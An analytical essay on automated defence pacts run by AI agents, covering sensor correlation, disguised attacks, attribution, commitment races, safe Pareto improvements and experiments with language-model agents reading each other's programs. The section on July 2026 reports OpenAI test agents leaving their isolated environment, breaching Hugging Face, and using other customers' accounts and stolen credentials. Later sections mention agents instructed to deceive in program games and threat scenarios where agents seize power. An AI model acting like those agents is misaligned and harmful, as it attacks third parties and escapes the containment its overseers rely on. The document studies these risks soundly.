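AI agents could be even less independent. If all four members run the same model on the same sensor data, they may always agree, and four votes then carry no more information than one. In that case, every threshold gives a true rate of 0.8 and a false rate of 0.1. Under unanimity, that false rate is a thousand times the 0.0001 that independent votes would give.

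Even partial dependence makes unanimity much less reliable. Suppose the members share a single reading in 10 percent of incidents and judge independently in the rest. The false rate under unanimity is then 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.0001, or about 0.01, which is a hundred times the rate if they always judged independently. Adding members doesn't solve the problem, because it can reduce only the independent errors.

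The coalition could use models from different developers and sensors from different suppliers, then test them on the same recorded incidents. But it would need tens of thousands of realistic examples to check whether joint false alarms occur only once in 10,000 peaceful incidents. It would also have to consider incidents that an enemy had designed to fool every member at once, which old records might not include.

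### Faked triggers

Unlike random errors, deliberate deception depends on what the challenger or the ally wants. Suppose the challenger can make its attack look like a response to a provocation, and the defender fights in provoked wars with probability f = 0.1. A successful disguise gives the challenger an expected payoff of 3 − 10 × 0.1 = 2, so the challenger gains by attacking if the disguise reduces that payoff by less than 2. Raising f enough to remove this incentive would free a bold ally to provoke a war, as in the case of an engineered declaration of independence.

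A disguise may fail, in which case the defender fights and the challenger loses 7. Even if the disguise takes no resources, it has to work more than 78 percent of the time to be worth trying. A bold ally that stages an attack on itself can succeed much less often and still benefit. If the deception works, the defender joins the war and the ally gains 8. If it fails, the defender treats the war as provoked and the ally expects to lose 1, so staging an attack is worthwhile if it works more than about 11 percent of the time.

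The ally may not need to stage anything. If the evidence is confused enough to make ORIGIN "unclear", PACT fights with probability 0.5, which is enough to tempt a bold ally. The ally can get that result by starting a war at night, among fishing boats, where nobody else has cameras. Lowering the probability enough to restrain the ally would invite the challenger to attack under the same conditions. Baliga and colleagues' advice to hold back after ambiguous attacks is therefore risky if the challenger can choose how ambiguous its attack is.

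The defender can discourage deception by using several sensors. If the challenger loses 0.5 for each sensor it corrupts, and a convincing disguise requires corrupting five, it loses 2.5 in total, more than the 2 it would gain. The sensors should have different owners and designs, or one trick might fool them all. Cameras can also sign and date their recordings so that later alterations can be detected, but a signature can't show that the scene in front of the camera was genuine.

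### What counts as a provocation

Perfect records would show who did what, but they wouldn't always settle who provoked whom. Suppose the challenger cuts one of the ally's undersea cables on day 1, the ally seizes one of the challenger's ships on day 10, and the challenger shells the ally's port on day 12. Even if everyone agrees on these facts, the result depends on how far back the program checks. If it checks only the previous seven days, it will count the ship seizure as the provocation and withhold military support from the ally. If it checks the previous thirty days, it will count the cable cutting as the start of the conflict and trigger that support.

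The parties can't use more data to decide how far back to look, or whether seizing a ship was a fair response to losing a cable. Those are questions about responsibility, and the ally and the challenger have opposite interests in the answers. The Taiwan proposals have the same problem. Under Cotton's rule, a declaration of independence is a provocation that forfeits American help. Someone who thinks a peaceful declaration can never justify an invasion would reject that rule without disputing any fact.

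The parties can define the triggering event in advance, which works well for some events. They could count any landing of more than 1,000 troops on the ally's main island as an attack, whatever happened before it. The defender would accept some risk of entrapment in return for a trigger that is hard to fake or dispute. For smaller incidents, a panel could decide whether an attack had occurred, but the ally would then be relying on the panel's judgement as well as the program. If nobody can observe the relevant actions, the defender is still in the situation where Benson expects conditional promises to be less attractive than probabilistic or unconditional ones.

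### Nine days in July 2026

A real intrusion shows how long these questions can stay open. In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been testing the agents' hacking abilities in an environment that was supposed to isolate them from the internet.

OpenAI's technical report dates the compromise of Hugging Face's systems to 11–13 July. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, gives a similar account in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), in which the attack began on 11 July and wound down after many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July. METR did not examine how OpenAI discovered its role, so the dates of that discovery come mainly from OpenAI's report.

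| Date in July 2026 | What happened | What a defender could have known |
|---|---|---|
| 11–13 | The agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems | An attack was under way |
| 16 | Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion | An autonomous AI system was responsible, but not whose |
| 17 | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the intrusion had affected its data | No change |
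| 19 | An internal alert led OpenAI to investigate unusual activity by its agents | No known link to Hugging Face |
| 20 | OpenAI found evidence that its agents were probably responsible | The likely attacker |
| 21 | OpenAI announced this publicly | The attacker, and its owner's explanation |

Suppose Hugging Face had been a protected ally, and a defender had committed to a program that would strike whoever attacked it. The main problem would have been identifying the attacker, not detecting the attack. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that the company had found and contained the intrusion but did not know which model had powered the agents.

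A program that retaliated against the apparent source as soon as it detected the attack could have hit people who had nothing to do with it. The agents had launched part of the attack from an application that belonged to a customer of the cloud company Modal. They had also used somebody else's account on another service to store credentials and attack code.

A program that waited for attribution would have done nothing until 20 July, nine days after the attack began and a week after it ended. The twelve-hour pause that might prevent a cascade would have been far too short. PACT's line for wars of unclear origin wouldn't have helped either, because it works only when the defender knows who is fighting and is unsure just about who started it, and a fair coin can't identify an unknown attacker. The program would need a separate line for that case, and the only safe instruction might be to help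 the victim repair and defend its systems.

The attribution also needed evidence from both sides. On 20 July OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them and had found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. A hostile challenger would have withheld its half of the evidence. The server name alone might not have been enough, since an attacker can leave false clues.

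Even the public accounts disagreed on some points. Satter, Seetharaman and Cai reported in *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* that the two companies first discussed the hack on or around 20 July, and that the FBI had heard about it before OpenAI noticed. OpenAI said the article contained several inaccuracies but did not identify them. In September, Reuters' *OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* described an outside researcher's evidence that the agents had been probing Hugging Face since 13 May. OpenAI replied that it had already disclosed the event of 13 May. A rule that depended on who acted first, and when, might have produced a different verdict in September than in July.

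Even with the attacker identified, the defender still had to determine whether the intrusion was deliberate. OpenAI (2026) said the models had been "hyperfocused" on solving their test and had gone to extreme lengths to do so. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face's chief executive strongly believed that OpenAI had "no malicious intent". If the defender had committed to responding to every unauthorised intrusion, it would have had to strike a company that had just admitted an accident. A rule limited to intended attacks would let any real attacker claim that its agents had escaped.

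A defender would usually learn whose army had landed on its ally's coast much sooner than it would learn who had stolen a dataset. A pact could therefore set separate rules for open and hidden attacks. For an open invasion, the program could trigger a military response after a short fixed pause. For a hidden attack, it could wait until the attacker was identified and then impose a financial penalty, which a wrongly accused party could recover. The challenger would still expect to pay for a hidden attack, and blaming the wrong party wouldn't start a war.

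## Which commitments the agents would choose

Suppose the agents solve both verification problems, so that everyone can check PACT's code and ORIGIN is always correct. PACT would then deter the challenger and restrain even a bold ally. The agents would still have to adopt it, and each party in the running example would prefer a different rule. The challenger wants p to be 0, because it then gains 3 by attacking. A bold ally wants f to be 1, because it then gains 8 by provoking a war. The defender wants f to be 0 and to spend as little as possible on the forces that back its promise.

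### What the folk theorems leave open

The folk theorems show that PACT can be an equilibrium, but also that many worse rules can be. Suppose losing the ally would be worse for the defender than an occasional unwanted war. The ally could submit a program that signs only if f = 1 and otherwise looks for another defender. The defender then does better by signing, and a bold ally has no reason to ask for less. A blank cheque is therefore an equilibrium, even though every agent can read the others' code.

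Threats can also settle who pays. Suppose keeping the promised forces ready costs 10 a year, and the pact is worth 8 a year each to the defender and the ally before that cost. Together they gain 6 by signing. The defender could submit a program that refuses any pact unless the ally pays 7.9, which leaves the ally with 0.1 and the defender with 5.9. The defender would lose that 5.9 if the program refused, but the ally can see that the program will carry out the threat, so the ally pays. In an equally good equilibrium, the ally makes the threat and the defender pays 7.9.

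In *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) explain why this abundance is a problem. To know whether a proposed deal is an improvement, the players need some idea of what would happen without it, and they may disagree about that. Their example is Chicken, a game in which each player wants to dare while the other swerves, and both suffer badly if both dare. If each player expects the other to swerve anyway, neither thinks a coin toss to decide who swerves is worth accepting, even though it looks fair. Players may also pretend to expect this to get a better deal.

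### A pact that neither side signs

The negotiation over the pact can become a game of Chicken. Suppose the defender and the ally can each hold firm, which means binding themselves to pay no more than 4, or yield, which means accepting a share of up to 6. If both yield, they pay 5 each. The defender's gain comes first in each cell:

| | Ally holds firm | Ally yields |
|---|---|---|
| Defender holds firm | No pact: 0, 0 | 4, 2 |
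| Defender yields | 2, 4 | 3, 3 |

Either agent does better by holding firm if it thinks the other is more than two-thirds likely to yield. If both think so, both hold firm and offer a total of 8 for forces that cost 10, so there is no pact. The challenger then knows that the defender won't fight, so nothing deters it from attacking. The ally now risks being abandoned during the negotiation rather than during the war. Binding commitments make this worse in one respect, because an agent that has bound itself to pay no more than 4 can't return with a better offer, as a diplomat could.

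Agents that can read each other's programs can still fail to agree if they have to choose those programs first. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) gives the example of two AI assistants arranging a meeting. Each principal has a favourite time, and both get a payoff of 0 if the assistants don't agree on a time. Each side wrongly expects the other's program to ask for the time its own principal prefers but give way to a program that never gives way. The best reply to the expected program is one that never gives way, so both sides submit one and the meeting doesn't happen.

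### Commitment races

Holding firm works best for whichever agent does it first. Once the ally learns that the defender can't pay more than 4, it yields, because it gains 2 by yielding and 0 by refusing. The ally has the same reason to bind itself before the defender does, which leads to what researchers call a commitment race.

The race is dangerous when checking a commitment takes time. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between AI systems, describes two systems that can each lock a successor into demanding 60 percent of something they both want. If neither can immediately verify what the other has done, both may lock in the demand before either learns that the other has.

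Faster verification helps only if the agents aren't in a hurry. Suppose each one binds itself at a random moment during a 30-day negotiation. If verification takes a day, the chance that both bind themselves before seeing the other's commitment is about 6.6 percent. If it takes an hour, the chance is about 0.3 percent. But an agent that wants to be first won't wait for a random moment. If both bind themselves in the first minute, a two-minute verification delay is enough to prevent the pact.

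An agent could try to avoid the collision by holding firm unless it finds that the other has made an incompatible commitment. The Center on Long-Term Risk doubts that this would always work. If the ally can see that the defender will back down, the ally can hold firm and leave the defender with 2. A defender that expects this may prefer a commitment with no exceptions. Revealing a willingness to compromise can therefore weaken an agent's position in the negotiation, even though PACT works in a war because its conditions are open.

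### A model of AI bargaining

DiGiovanni (2026), in *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, sets out how a negotiation between two agents with such abilities might go. Applied to the defence pact, the model works like this:

1. Each agent prepares, for example by thinking about its strategy or developing better ways to prove its commitments.
2. At any point, an agent can bind itself to a limit on the program it will use. The ally might rule out paying more than 5, or hand the rest of the negotiation to a successor with a fixed goal.
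3. An agent can also open or close the channels through which it would learn about the other's commitments.
4. The agents continue in this way, in any order, until each knows the single program that the other will use. DiGiovanni calls this time T.
5. After T, the agents bargain as their programs direct. Each credibly reports what it demands and what it will do if they fail to agree.
6. If their demands are compatible, they divide the benefits accordingly. If one has locked in a demand for 50 percent and the other for 70 percent, each carries out its plan for failure, which might be to walk away or to fight.

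In DiGiovanni's simplified example of a conditional program, an agent demands everything if it can prove that the other agent would eventually give in. Otherwise, it accepts no less than half and fights if they disagree. This program exploits agents that give in too easily, much as PrudentBot defects against unconditional cooperators.

In the model, an agent may also have a reason not to look at the other's commitments. Suppose the defender wants to use a carefully designed program but can't yet prove that it will. The ally could lock in a high demand in the meantime, but it gains only if the defender finds out and gives way. The defender can remove the temptation by closing its information channel until its own program is ready. But the ally can have the same reason to close its channel, so even with verification technology available, the two may make incompatible demands and discover this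 only when they reopen their channels.

DiGiovanni assumes that every commitment is fully credible and that neither agent has private information, so the failures in the model don't come from bad verification. DiGiovanni doesn't assume that the agents settle into an equilibrium or judge each other's plans accurately, and doesn't estimate how often they would fail to agree. The model covers only two agents and leaves out reputation, which matters to a defender with several allies. Such a defender might hold firm against one ally, at the risk of losing it, to discourage the others from asking for more.

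### Safe Pareto improvements

Agents that can't agree on a fair split may still agree to make disagreement less harmful. A Pareto improvement leaves nobody worse off and at least one party better off. A safe Pareto improvement is a change in how the agents bargain that has this effect whatever strategies they started with. For example, two parties about to fight over territory could hold a lottery instead, with each party's chance of getting the territory equal to its chance of winning the war.

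DiGiovanni and colleagues construct such improvements from programs that can renegotiate. In the negotiation over the pact, both agents might start with programs that hold firm, and the renegotiation would then go as follows:

1. Each agent checks whether the other's program can renegotiate. If it can't, the original program runs unchanged.
2. If both can renegotiate, they work out what their original programs would have done together. Here the result is no pact, and each gets 0.
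3. Each agent lists the outcomes it would accept instead. The list can depend on the other agent's program.
4. If the lists overlap, a rule that they settled on beforehand picks an outcome from the overlap. If not, there is no pact.

The defender lists outcomes that give the ally exactly 2, the amount it would have got by yielding, and give the defender at least 2. The ally lists outcomes that give the defender exactly 2 and itself at least 2. The only outcome on both lists gives each of them 2. They can reach it by signing the pact and paying 6 each, with the extra 2 going to something neither values. This is wasteful, but the ally has a defender, and both agents are better off than without a pact.

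If the fallback gave the ally 3, the ally would do better by holding firm than by yielding, even if it knew the defender would hold firm too. To prevent this, the fallback wastes some value and gives the ally only 2, which is no more than it would get by yielding.

DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, each player expects to do at least as well with a program of this kind as without it. If both use one, each is sure to get at least its lowest payoff from any efficient outcome, which is 2 in this example. The players must be able to read each other's code exactly, and they must choose their programs independently. Each must also be certain that the other won't treat it worse for being willing to renegotiate or for listing extra outcomes. The rule for choosing from the overlap must not leave anyone worse off when the players add outcomes that are better for both. A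 player that expects the same payoff either way must choose the program that renegotiates.

Even under these conditions, the guarantee can be worth very little. If the agents could agree on any split of the 10, one efficient outcome would have the ally paying 8 and gaining nothing. The theorem would then guarantee the ally a payoff of only 0, which is what it gets with no pact. DiGiovanni and colleagues also show that players can fail to improve on the guaranteed payoffs even if they renegotiate repeatedly.

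The fallback also creates moral hazard, because it can embolden the negotiators much as a defender's promise emboldens its ally. Without the fallback, an agent that holds firm risks getting 0. With it, the agent gets 2 if its partner also holds firm and 4 if its partner yields. An agent that yields gets 2 and 3 in the same two cases. Holding firm is therefore never worse, but if both agents do it, they get 2 each instead of the 3 each they would have had if both had yielded.

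The Center on Long-Term Risk expects agents to accept a safe Pareto improvement only if their acceptance doesn't lead the other side to demand more. It hasn't settled which of two definitions of this condition agents would require. The condition could mean that an agent makes the same demands as if its partner had refused to take part, or as if it had known in advance that its partner would refuse.

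The Center's unpublished work suggests that the main argument still holds when one agent commits before the other, but the Center wants to check this. Agents might also judge partners by crude signs, such as whether they renegotiate at all, and bargain harder with those that do. The Center thinks the published algorithm needs changing because it offers its fallback unconditionally, which invites exploitation.

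Timing may matter more than any of these factors. The Center expects advanced AI systems to use safe Pareto improvements by default, but worries that earlier systems or their owners will first make crude commitments that rule out such improvements. An improved outcome can also still be terrible. In one of the Center's examples, two agents are negotiating over the values of a successor, and one threatens to set off a doomsday device. Renegotiation removes the device, but both agents still try to seize power.

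Payments could make more improvements possible. In Sauerberg and Oesterheld's approach, players first play a symbolic game with the same strategic structure as the real one, then carry out actions and payments that make every result at least as good for both. In one version of Chicken, each player then loses 2 instead of 9 when both dare, and gains 4 instead of 3 when both swerve. In tests of several methods on 50,000 random two-player games of each size from three to nine actions per player, payments made improvements of this symbolic kind much more common and larger. But payments also tended to make it harder for players to agree on which improvement to use, because they can shift gains from one player to the other.

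### When being readable does harm

Some agents might refuse to enter a pact that requires them to be readable. But in *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023) find that letting one player pay to simulate the other, and so learn exactly what it will do, can make both better off if simulation is cheap enough and only a lack of trust prevents cooperation. In their example, Alice is deciding whether to let a company's AI manage her savings of $100,000. If the AI is honest, she and the company share a profit of $50,000, but the company could steal everything. Without simulation, she declines. If she can simulate the AI for $7,000, there is an equilibrium in which she does so five times out of six and the company cheats 7 percent of the time. Alice then expects to gain $16,250 and the company $25,000.

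Simulation can also leave both players worse off. Two partners could each earn 100 from a joint project, and one would then protect her money with a password. If her partner can simulate her, he will learn the password and steal the money, so she refuses to start the project. A defender that expects inspection to expose its weak points has the same reason to stay out of a pact.

The damage in this example comes from lost privacy. Kovařík and colleagues rule out one kind of threat by assuming that a player who simulates another always chooses the best response, and so never carries out a threat if doing so would leave it worse off. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (2024) shows how threats can spoil the benefits of simulation. In one of its theorems, the player being simulated sees the other player's move before choosing its own.

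Suppose the ally can simulate the defender, and the defender sees the ally's offer before replying. The defender can adopt a policy of replying as harshly as possible to every offer except one, and can make even that offer worth no more to the ally than what it could have guaranteed itself. The ally then gains nothing by simulating the defender, so any cooperation that depended on simulation disappears. The demand that the ally pay 7.9 comes close to such a policy.

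### Experiments with agents that read programs

Researchers have begun to test whether language models can play these games. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) first tested whether models could understand other players' programs. They asked models to predict whether each of 239 programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma would cooperate for ten rounds with a player that always cooperates. OpenAI's o4-mini was right 88 percent of the time when the programs' names and comments were hidden, and 84.2 percent of the time when nearly every name in the code was scrambled. The models made more mistakes with programs that used randomness, so they might also have more trouble predicting a published lottery than a deterministic rule.

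Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had pairs of agents running the model Kimi K2 write programs that played against each other. The programs played the repeated prisoner's dilemma and a coin-collecting game on a grid, and the agents could rewrite them after each of ten matches. The researchers told some agents only to maximise their own score, some to do so without deception or exploitation, and some to deceive where it helped.

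All three types generally scored best against the cooperative agents, which the others exploited moderately. By GPT-4o's classification, only the deceptive agents often wrote programs designed mainly to mislead. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also simulated a population in which successful types became more common. The purely self-interested agents took over in the coin game, while either the cooperative or the deceptive type could become established in the prisoner's dilemma.

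These results suggest that the commitments agents choose will depend heavily on their owners' instructions, and that competition won't reliably favour honest ones. But the agents could replace their programs after every match, so they weren't making lasting commitments. A binding defence pact might make agents choose more carefully or race to commit first.

Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, had o4-mini repeatedly improve one player's program in response to the other's. The players quickly found the best joint result in three simple games, but results were unstable in a harder game where two players had to gather food together. In the three simple games, both players received identical payoffs, so they had nothing to bargain over. The experiment is evidence that models can coordinate through code when their interests are identical,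 but a defender and its ally share only some interests.

*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) tests a kind of safe Pareto improvement meant to make threats less harmful. An owner gives its agent a surrogate goal, such as preventing others from burning their own money. Someone who would have threatened to spend $100 on harming the owner can then threaten to burn $100 instead. The agent is as likely to give in as before, but if it refuses, the owner is not harmed. An ally's agent might similarly treat a threat to waste missiles on an empty range as seriously as a threat to fire them at a port. This would work only if the challenger believed that the agent cared equally about both.

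In 101 invented scenarios, Oesterheld and colleagues compared four ways of getting language models to respond to surrogate threats as they would to ordinary ones. Simply instructing the model worked much less well than fine-tuning it or using a three-step procedure, in which the model detects a surrogate threat, translates it into an ordinary one, and answers the translation in a fresh session that needn't mention surrogate goals. This procedure also had the fewest side effects on the models' other behaviour. The tests show that a model can imitate the required behaviour, but not that it could prove this to a challenger. The fine-tuning experiments used GPT-3.5, which is much older than the models agents use now.

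No published experiment appears to have tested a defence pact with verified commitments, or bargaining among three or more language-model agents that can read one another's programs. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner leave coalitions to future work. An experiment on alliances would need a defender, a protected ally and a challenger, with the defender and the ally free to propose values of p and f and a split of the costs. Researchers could then measure how often the ally ended up without a pact, and how often a bold ally obtained a promise of help in wars it had provoked.
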